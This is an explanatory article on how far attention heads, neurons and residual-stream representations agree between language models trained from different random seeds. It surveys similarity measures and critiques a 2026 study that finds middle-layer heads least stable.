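# How far the middle layers of language models differ between training runs, and which interpretability findings carry over

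## Comparing the insides of two trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. For most findings about language models, they have examined only one trained copy of one model. Training starts from random weights. If a team trains the same design again on the same text but starts from different random weights, the second network predicts about as well as the first but ends up with quite different weights.

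Suppose the team had found a component in layer 5 of the first network that copies information from the previous occurrence of the current word. Does the second network have such a component, and is it near layer 5? Would a match be more likely for a component in layer 1? In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads, the components that move information between words. They found that the answer depends on depth and that heads in the middle layers match least well, though other comparisons give different results.

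Bali and colleagues use the example of a model trained on data about a disease to show why it matters whether findings carry over between training runs. A mechanism found in one such model cannot be taken as an explanation of the disease until it also appears in retrained copies.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses an embedding table to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers. Because models differ in their number of layers, a layer's position is easier to compare across models as relative depth, which is its position divided by the number of layers, so 0.5 is the middle of any model.

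At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as two additions (leaving out a normalisation step):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The layer's attention heads make the first addition to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. For each position, a head computes weights, adding up to one, over that position and the earlier ones. It uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The weights for all positions form a table, called the head's attention pattern, that shows which positions each position reads from.

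The second addition comes from a feed-forward block (the MLP in the formula), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to the size of the stream. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

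A circuit is a set of these components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. A training run is one complete training of a network from random initial weights. The seed is the number that determines those weights and, in some studies, the random order of the data.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the guess that separate training runs learn the same things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave it the form that most later work starts from: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. The researchers worked on image models, had found curve-detecting neurons in four architectures, and called their evidence anecdotal. They also noted that two units can correlate strongly yet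 detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies, and this remains a difficulty.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and recognise its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

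"The same" can mean several things here. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels:

- **Functional:** the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as the same next-token predictions.
- **Algorithmic:** they get there by the same steps. Two networks that both sort strings may or may not use the same sorting algorithm.
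- **Representational:** their activations contain the same information, for instance each token's position in the text.
- **Implementation:** individual components specialise in the same way, so that a given head or neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other.

All four are matters of degree, and agreement in outputs guarantees little about the rest. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, two networks that behave alike may have quite dissimilar activations. If two networks behave differently, however, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

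*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. The paper's results fit the weak form, in which models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group (for example, addition modulo 113) all learned the same general algorithm, but different seeds led to different building blocks for it. For addition, the building blocks are rotations at different frequencies, so two networks can both add by composing rotations without sharing any frequency. Studying one network would therefore reveal the general algorithm but not necessarily which frequencies another network uses.

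Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence for weak universality is better than the evidence for strong universality. Support for the strong form usually comes from numerical similarity scores between layers, and they note that recent studies have found those results fragile.

Gurnee and colleagues compared runs that differ only in their random seed because this is the smallest change one can make between runs. Agreement between seeds therefore gives a rough upper bound on the agreement to expect when size, data or architecture changes too.

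### Permutation and rotation

Subtracting one network's weights from another's is not a reliable way to compare them, because networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight matrices but not what the block computes. A block with ten neurons has 3,628,800 such equivalent orderings, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

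Heads within a layer have no natural order either. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a circuit reported as "layer 3, head 1" and "layer 4, head 2" lists positions in one model, and there is no reason to expect the same function at the same positions in another. Trott suggests checking instead whether heads do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

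The coordinates of the residual stream can be rotated, as well as reordered, without changing the model's outputs. Any rotation works if it is applied to everything that components add to the stream and reversed wherever a component reads from it, though it may change every coordinate of every vector. Barez and colleagues explain that neurons can't be rotated this way because the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately. This makes the individual neuron axes meaningful (a "privileged basis"), whereas no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether coordinate 200 of the stream means the same thing in two runs, but one can ask this about neurons once they have been correctly paired.

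Klabunde and colleagues arrange the differences that a comparison could ignore in a hierarchy. It runs from reordering, through rotation, to any invertible linear transformation (which may also stretch and shear), and finally to those transformations plus a constant shift. A linear layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of its input, which is a reason to ignore all of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against ignoring stretching. Stretching affects training, since gradient descent makes its fastest progress along the directions in which activations vary most. Those directions tend to be similar in networks trained from different seeds, and a measure that ignores stretching discards this similarity.

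### The measures

Each of the following methods compares the activations that the two runs produce on the same inputs. X is a table of activations from one layer of run A, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and Y is the corresponding table from run B. Each column has had its average subtracted.

**Attention patterns** are the easiest to compare, because their rows and columns stand for positions in the prompt, which are the same for every run. Bali and colleagues flatten each pattern into one long vector and take the cosine similarity of two such vectors, meaning their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. They average this over a set of prompts P, keep the best-matching head h′ in the same layer of the other run, and average over all the other runs. For a head h in run m, with N runs in total, the result is its seed stability:

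$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Taking the maximum makes the order of the heads irrelevant. The score measures where a head copies from but not what it copies, so two heads with identical patterns may still have different effects. Attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads can score well above zero, and a stability of 0.7 is weaker evidence of similarity than a correlation of 0.7 would be.

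**Neuron correlation** works in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations over 100 million tokens and looked, for each neuron i in one model, for the neuron j in each other model m whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation ρ with its own. Searching through thousands of candidates will turn up some fairly good match by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho^{m}_{i,j}-\max_{j}\bar\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big)$$

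Here M is the set of other models, and the barred term is the best correlation after a random matrix, approximately a rotation, mixes the other model's neurons within each layer. If individual neurons matched across models no better than these random mixtures do, the two terms would be about equal. Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal when the difference exceeds 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. The measure does not change when neurons are reordered or when a neuron's scale or average level changes, but a rotation can sharply reduce it.

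**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) compares whole layers. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced it for neural networks, define it as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read the formula. For each run, draw up a table of how similar every input is to every other input, judged by the dot products of their activations. CKA is then the cosine between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations leaves it unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by one constant. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds duplicated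 and redundant features to the list of things that can lower the score between networks that are otherwise equivalent. The same paper notes that a score vouches only for the inputs in the sample.

CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and deleted its directions of variation one by one, smallest first. The change measured by CKA exceeded the usual difference between two seeds only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that read sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Two runs can therefore have a high CKA and still differ a lot in the smaller directions.

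**SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) takes a more forgiving view. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first keep only enough of each layer's main directions to account for 99% of its variance, on the grounds that the rest is mostly noise. They then look for the linear combination of units in A and the linear combination in B that correlate best, then for the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations:

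$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{\min(m_1,m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

with m₁ and m₂ the numbers of directions kept. In their demonstration, two small networks from different random starts looked unrelated when they plotted the most active neurons, and almost identical along the directions that SVCCA picked out. The score does not change under any invertible linear transformation, provided (as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) cautions) that the first step still keeps the same subspace. Such tolerance has a price. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that forgives all invertible linear transformations gives every representation of full rank the same score. One can get a perfect match simply by using too little data.

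**Fitted linear maps** are the most direct option. Use least squares to find the matrix B that best predicts X from Y, and report the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1-\min_B \frac{\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Unlike CKA, this measure depends on direction, so A may be easier to predict from B than B from A. Any invertible linear transformation of Y leaves the score unchanged, but the score still counts variance in X that the network may not use.

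Model stitching replaces variance with performance. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connect the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer s, usually linear. If r is the function that the lower layers compute, and A with the subscript >ℓ is everything in network A above layer ℓ, the stitching penalty is

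$$\min_{s}\; \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

or in words, how much worse the hybrid does than A on its own. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand useless random coordinates to a layer would lower its CKA with the original, while a stitch can just throw them away. To check that the stitch was not learning the task by itself, they also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high. Image classifiers that differed only in their seed stitched together with at most about 3% extra error, in cases where CKA could fall as low as zero. They took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike inside, against a "snowflakes" scenario in which each is different.

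A successful stitch may not show that the two layers are alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks they could stitch together layers that were far apart, as long as the layer supplying the activations came later in its own network than the layer receiving them. They suspect that the stitch produced some other input that happens to give good results, instead of recovering the one the upper layers normally receive. A low penalty shows only that B's layer contains what A's upper layers need, in a form a linear map can extract.

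These measures can disagree about the same networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different initializations, then tested how often each measure matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. CKA succeeded 99% of the time, linear regression 45%, and two versions of SVCCA 10% and 15%. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well. Ding and colleagues used a relative of SVCCA to compare BERT models trained from different seeds. By that measure, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own model.

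These two tests don't fully establish that CKA is the better measure, because they are partly circular. Both assume that networks trained from different seeds are alike, and mark a measure down if it doesn't rate them as similar. A measure chosen this way therefore gives only weak independent evidence about whether seeds are alike. Ding and colleagues recognized this problem and scored measures by how well they track differences in what a layer can do, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on it. Neither CKA nor the relatives of SVCCA did best overall. The most consistent measure was orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older method that finds the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other and measures the remaining gap.

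### A worked example

For example, a layer with two units might receive the same four inputs in two training runs. In run A, the inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). In run B, they produce the same points rotated by 45 degrees: (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41).

The runs look rather different when compared neuron by neuron. Over the four inputs, A's first neuron has the values 1, −1, 0, 0, and B's first neuron has 0.71, −0.71, −1.41, 1.41. Both neurons average zero, so their correlation is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, 1.41 / (1.41 × 2.24), or about 0.45. B's second neuron also gives 0.45, so A's first neuron has no better match in B. For CKA, XᵀX has 2 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(4 + 64) = √68. A rotation changes none of the sizes in the formula, so CKA is 68 / (√68 ×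 √68) = 1.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose run C is run A with its first neuron multiplied by four, which gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2). Every neuron then has a perfect counterpart, but CKA drops to 128/272, or 0.47.

| Measure | A and B (rotated) | A and C (one neuron stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for A's first neuron | 0.45 | 1 |
| Best match for A's second neuron | 0.89 | 1 |
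| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted linear map (R²) | 1 | 1 |

Which row to believe depends on what the two units are. If they are coordinates of the residual stream, run B is the same as run A in different coordinates, and the 0.45 is an artefact of the coordinates used to compare them. If they are feed-forward neurons, the 0.45 reflects a real difference in what each neuron responds to, even though the next layer of weights could undo the rotation and produce the same output.

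The claim that "the middle layers differ" is only definite if it specifies which units are compared and by what measure. Bali and colleagues report that, across one set of retrained models, attention heads match worst at mid-depth while the residual stream is comparatively stable. These findings are consistent because they concern different units.

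## Attention heads in retrained models

The most direct evidence on attention heads comes from 1,210 small language models that Bali and colleagues trained for the purpose. The models cover 26 configurations, 24 of which have 50 copies each, trained from different seeds. These 24 are all the combinations of three depths (2, 4 or 8 layers), two numbers of heads per layer (8 or 16), two designs (an ordinary transformer or an "attention-only" one without feed-forward blocks) and two optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights during training. The other two configurations use the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2 small, one with each optimizer, and have only five copies each.

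The researchers trained the models with up to 8 layers on 2 billion tokens of web text, and the 12-layer models on 9 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. To compare heads, they gave every copy the same 100 prompts, which they had ChatGPT write. The prompts were unfinished passages of 15 to 80 tokens and included stories, interviews, recipes, contract clauses and code fragments.

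### How the score works

The seed stability score is easiest to follow on a small example. Suppose head h is in layer 5 of run 1, and layer 5 of run 2 has just three heads, a, b and c. With two prompts and invented numbers, the cosine similarities between h's attention pattern and theirs might be:

| Pair | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| h and b | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
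| h and c | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The best match for h in run 2 is b, at 0.75. If the best match in run 3 averages 0.65 and there are no more runs, the seed stability of h is the mean of the two, 0.70. For most configurations, Bali and colleagues averaged over 49 other runs. A layer's stability is the mean of its heads' stabilities. For their curves by depth, they compared the heads of one run per configuration, which they call the anchor, with those of all the other runs.

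The best match is chosen after averaging over prompts, so h can't match a on one prompt and b on the next. But two heads in run 1 can both have b as their best match, so a run with two heads of the same kind can get a perfect score against a run with only one.

For a sense of scale, a head that puts all of its attention on one token has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with a head that splits its attention equally between that token and another.

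### Stability at each depth

In the ordinary 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average head stability falls from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises again in the last layers. In some layers the heads are all stable or all unstable, while other layers have both kinds. Even in the middle layers, some heads have close matches in the other runs.

In the ten configurations with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer lies at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8 (layers 4 to 6 out of 8, or layers 5 to 9 out of 12). The optimizer does not significantly affect where the least stable layer falls.

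The gap between a model's most stable and least stable layers is larger in deeper models. Some of this increase would occur even if depth had no effect on stability, because the extremes of a larger set of layers tend to be further apart. Models with 8 heads per layer also have slightly larger gaps than models with 16. This may also be a statistical effect. A head's best match tends to be closer among 16 candidates than among 8, and the unstable layers have the most room to improve, so more candidates would narrow the gap.

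The dip in the middle layers remained when Bali and colleagues allowed a head's match to come from any layer. Scores rose only slightly, as one would expect from a larger pool of candidates. Most heads had their best match at the same depth or close to it. In the middle layers, the best matches were spread more widely across neighbouring layers, so a comparison within one layer misses some counterparts there, but too few to explain the dip.

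Longer prompts lowered the scores. Bali and colleagues took 20 texts of 50 words, cut them to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words, and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in a longer text. Part of the fall, though, is a matter of arithmetic. Take a head that always reads from the first token and another that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. These heads have little in common, but at the first position both can only read from that position, and at the second there are only two options. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity comes to

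$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\Big)}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The score that two unrelated heads get by default drops as the prompt grows, so stability would probably fall with length even if the heads matched equally well throughout.

### Matches that arise by chance

Default similarity is also a problem when comparing one layer with another, and here it matters more, because the dip is a comparison between layers. Bali and colleagues subtract no chance level from their score, whereas Gurnee and colleagues subtracted one when they compared neurons. Two layers with invented numbers show what can go wrong:

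| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between different heads of the layer (b) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Stability score (S) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Excess, S − b | 0 | 0.4 |
| Excess as a share of the maximum, (S − b)/(1 − b) | 0 | 0.57 |

A head in layer X matches its supposed counterpart in another run no better than it matches the other heads in its own layer, so its score of 0.9 is not evidence that it has a counterpart. In layer Y, a score of 0.7 is evidence of an imperfect counterpart. Layer X has the higher raw score, but layer Y is more reproducible once the scores are corrected for similarity between heads in the same layer.

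Something like this could be happening in the real models. Bali and colleagues measured how much each head resembles the others in its own layer, and found that heads in the middle layers resemble each other least. They present this as a separate finding, that middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. But it also means that the chance level is lowest where the scores are lowest. Subtracting the chance level would make the dip shallower, and might remove it.

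Unrelated heads look alike partly because of the attention sink, the tendency of heads to put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as a sink if its average attention to the first token of a 64-token text exceeded 0.3. By this standard, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and 99% of those in Meta's LLaMA3-8B are sinks. If two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and 0.2 on one other token, and that other token is different for each head, their cosine similarity is still 0.94. Gu and colleagues also found that heads copy very little from the first token, because the vector they copy from it is unusually small. A close match between two sinks may therefore show only that both heads are doing very little on those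 prompts.

Sinks are more common at some depths than at others. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found none in the first two layers of any model examined, although sinks make up at least 70% of all heads in some of the models, such as Pythia 410M, which belongs to a family of open models used to study training. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-3-4B, heads that spread their attention evenly are concentrated in the lower layers, while deeper heads mostly attend to the first token or follow the diagonal of the attention pattern. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers have similar patterns made up of vertical columns, meaning that every position attends to the same few tokens. Heads that spread their attention evenly near the input and sinks near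 the output would raise the chance level at both ends of the network and leave it lower in the middle.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Bali and colleagues' models, since most of these observations come from larger ones. Gu and colleagues trained a model closer to that size, with 10 layers and about 60 million non-embedding parameters, and only 18% of its heads were sinks. Sinks probably inflate the late-layer scores less in models this small than in LLaMA3-8B.

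The average resemblance between heads in a layer is too low a baseline, because the stability score uses the best match among 8 or more candidates. A fairer baseline for a head would be its best match among the other heads in its own layer and run. If no head in another run matches it more closely than that, there is no sign of a counterpart. Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their models, so anyone could compute this baseline.

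Other work on attention heads already makes corrections of this kind. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) takes the cosine between a head's output and the current token's vector for copying, then subtracts the cosine between that output and the vector of a randomly chosen earlier token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares the 16 heads that matter most for copying one text with the 16 that matter most for copying another, within the same model. Two random sets of K heads, drawn from N, would share about K/(2N − K) of all the heads that appear in either set. With K = 16 and N = 200, that is 4%. N excludes sink heads, because including them would lower the chance level and make the overlap look more impressive.

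The missing correction mainly weakens conclusions drawn from high scores. Low scores are informative without it. If a head in layer 5 has an average cosine of 0.70 with its best match, then that layer of the other run usually contains no head with nearly the same pattern. The finding that many middle heads lack a close counterpart therefore stands, at least for these models and prompts. The claim that heads in early and late layers are more reproducible is weaker, because it depends on scores that could be high for other reasons.

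The score also ignores what heads write to the residual stream. This matters for heads such as induction heads, which must both find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a method for finding the training texts that build induction heads worked better when it scored heads by both their attention pattern and what they write than when it used the attention pattern alone.

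### Query weights and weight decay

Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. A head uses its query weights to compute a raw score for each position it could read from, then converts these scores into its attention weights.

The evidence is one correlation per configuration, calculated across its layers. In the 2-layer models, each correlation is based on only two points, which always lie on a line, so it can only be 1 or −1. Seven of these eight correlations are −1. The other 18 are all negative and range from −0.03 to −0.96. The 12-layer design has correlations of −0.51 and −0.82.

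Most of these correlations are also weak evidence individually. With four layers, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight is. With eight layers, the threshold is about −0.71, and two of the eight pass it. It would still be odd for all 18 to be negative if there were no relation, even given that the configurations share much of their design and data.

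To test whether unchecked growth of the weights causes the instability, the researchers changed the optimizer. They compared Adam, a standard choice, without weight decay to AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the ordinary 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, but the gain was small in ordinary models with 2 or 4 layers. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers.

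AdamW made the heads more stable, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was nearly the same for both optimizers in most configurations. To check the mechanism, Bali and colleagues measured the heads' outputs and found them consistently smaller with AdamW. Developers normally train language models with some weight decay, so the AdamW results are probably the better guide to models in use. The drop to 0.70 in the 8-layer model comes from the Adam baseline, so it may overstate how unstable heads in those models are.

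The improvement may only reflect more diffuse attention. Larger query weights produce larger raw attention scores, which concentrate a head's attention on fewer tokens. Two heads that each concentrate on a single token have a cosine similarity near 1 if it is the same token and near 0 if it isn't, while two heads that spread their attention evenly have a similarity of 1 whatever else they do. If weight decay spreads attention more evenly, stability scores will rise even when the heads are no more alike in function. This would also explain the correlation with query weights. One could test this by checking whether AdamW also raises the similarity between different heads in the same layer. If that rises by as much as the similarity between runs, the gain is an artefact.

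Sinks are another possible confounder, but probably a minor one here. Gu and colleagues found that weight decay increased the share of heads that were sinks in their models, from 15% without weight decay to 18% with a decay of 0.1 and 41% with a decay of 0.5. Bali and colleagues used 0.1, and an increase of three percentage points is too small to explain a substantial gain in stability.

In the 12-layer models, which use the GPT-2-small design, comparing Adam with AdamW doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. The models trained with AdamW had twice the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, of those trained with Adam, and Gu and colleagues found that sinks are less pronounced in models trained at lower learning rates. The comparison also rests on five runs per optimizer. Both optimizers used the same learning rate in the smaller models, so the 8-layer results are a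 cleaner test.

### The steadier residual stream

Many heads differ between runs, yet the runs make very similar predictions. Bali and colleagues suggest that this may be because the residual stream is more alike across runs than the heads are. They recorded the stream in each layer just after the attention heads added their output, and compared runs using a nonlinear version of CKA, which measures how similar two inputs are by the distance between their activations. Across configurations, the stream scored consistently higher than the heads in the same layer, and the choice of optimizer made no major difference to its score.

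This comparison is weak evidence because the two scores are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 don't show that the stream is more consistent between runs. The scores also have different chance levels. The stream at each position starts as a vector for the token at that position, and both runs receive the same tokens, so some agreement comes from the input before any head has acted.

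A fairer test would apply the same measure to the heads and the residual stream. For instance, it could compute CKA between two runs for the combined output of a layer's heads, and then for the stream. Until someone does this, it is safer to conclude only that the stream has high CKA between seeds in these small models. Other studies have compared whole layers in more detail and on larger models.

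### Which heads matter

Unstable heads would matter less if models barely used them. To test how much models rely on them, Bali and colleagues set the output of each head in the anchor run to zero, one head at a time, and measured how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that removing less stable heads tends to raise perplexity more.

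The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in deeper layers. The abstract states without qualification that unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than others in the same layer. A summary for general readers on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, limits the finding to "some deeper layers", which fits the evidence better. Each correlation uses only one data point per head in the layer, so it has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant with 8 heads, or about 0.58 with 12. The test also covers only one run of each configuration and, judging by the length of the prompts, between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens of text.

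If the trend is real, sinks could explain it without unstable heads being special. A sink in one run is easy to match with one in another because sinks look alike, and removing it does little harm because it copies little. Heads that do more specific work would have lower stability scores and larger effects. Sinks are rare or absent in the first layers of the models that Xu examined, which would explain why the relation appears only in deeper layers. The finding that unstable heads matter more would then mean roughly that heads that do something matter more than heads that do nothing. Recomputing the correlations without the sinks would show whether they explain the trend.

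### Other studies with several seeds

The study closest in design is by Xu, who trained a model with 8 layers, 16 heads per layer and 51 million parameters from six seeds. The training text was simple stories, with added passages that state a secret code and ask for it later. All six runs learned to give the code, but they used different heads. In one run, four heads in the first layer were important. Removing them cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference. In the other five runs, the important heads were in late layers.

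A different head number within the same layer would mean nothing, but a move from the first layer to a late one is a real difference. Both layers are outside the middle of the network, among the layers that Bali and colleagues found most stable. The two results are compatible because a layer can have a high average score even when the few heads that perform a particular task are somewhere else. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a specific mechanism can be found again.

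He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, counted how many heads a model needs for a task rather than identifying which ones. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ only in random seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name (here, "Mary"). They replaced the activations of sets of heads with those from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt.

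All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, and the other five models each needed two. With a stricter threshold for success, those five needed two or three, depending on the seed. This difference between seeds is modest, and the count can vary by as much within a single run. It rises whenever a set of heads falls just below the threshold, and in one model it went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

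Training runs look more alike when researchers compare kinds of heads instead of individual heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) includes three retrained copies of a small attention-only model. The original and every copy had a head that reads from the current token, at least one that reads from the previous token, and at least one induction head. They differed only in the number of each kind, with some runs having one and others two. The score used by Bali and colleagues would not register this difference, because it allows two heads to share a match.

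Trott followed previous-token heads in several seeds of the Pythia models and found that they emerge at almost the same time, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but that their layer varies considerably between seeds. Bali and colleagues have a similar result for heads in general. They described each head by how far apart its outputs are for different prompts, then used these descriptions to place heads from all their runs and configurations on a two-dimensional map. The heads clustered by relative depth, whatever the total number of layers. Such maps can make clusters look tidier than they are, but the result suggests that depth constrains the general character of a head even when the head has no exact counterpart in another run.

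These studies support the broader point that retrained models can do the same task with different heads, but none of them repeats the measurement by depth, so the evidence for the dip comes from only one set of experiments. The largest model in that set has 124 million parameters, and the models with up to 8 layers were trained on no more text than Pythia models have been by the time their previous-token heads appear. The comparison is rough because Bali and colleagues used much smaller batches, and so took many more steps over the same amount of text, but middle heads might still become more alike with longer training. The Pythia seeds that Trott used would be a good place to check, since those models were trained for much longer and copies were saved during training.

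## Neurons and sparse features across models

Gurnee and colleagues did the founding study of how well feed-forward neurons match between training runs. They compared five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. For each neuron, they measured how much its correlation with its best match, in any layer of the other runs, exceeds its correlation with the best random mixture of neurons. They call this difference excess correlation, and count neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 as universal.

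Only 1,253 neurons in one run of GPT-2 medium pass, a little over 1%. The share is about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same width and number of layers as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with near-duplicates in the same model. These duplicates may matter more than size, since a neuron is easier to match if the other run contains several versions of it.

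A neuron with a close match in one other run usually has one in all the others. For universal neurons, the best correlation is on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar run. Most neurons also have their best match at a similar depth, as attention heads do.

A neuron can fail the excess correlation test even if other runs contain the same information. Suppose a neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with its best match in another run and 0.6 with the best random mixture of that run's neurons. Its excess is 0.3, so it doesn't count as universal, although the other run clearly contains the same signal. That signal is spread over so many neurons that a random mixture picks it up too. The 1% figure is therefore the share of neurons that have individual counterparts, and two runs could share far more than 1% of their information.

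### Where the universal neurons are

Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of neurons that detect one specific thing. The activations of other neurons (before the nonlinear function) look more like a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests to find out what the universal neurons respond to, and separately examined which output tokens neurons make more or less likely. In GPT-2 medium, whose layers they number from 0 to 23, the main kinds are at quite different depths:

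| Kind of neuron | What it responds to or does | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word | One particular word or piece of a word | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | The token just before the current one | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and so on | Throughout |
| Prediction | Makes a related set of next tokens more likely | From about halfway, increasingly |
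| Suppression | Makes a related set of next tokens less likely | The very end |

Previous-token neurons are about a quarter of the way into the model. Many other neurons respond to topics and contexts, such as places in Japan or text that isn't in English. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens beginning with it.

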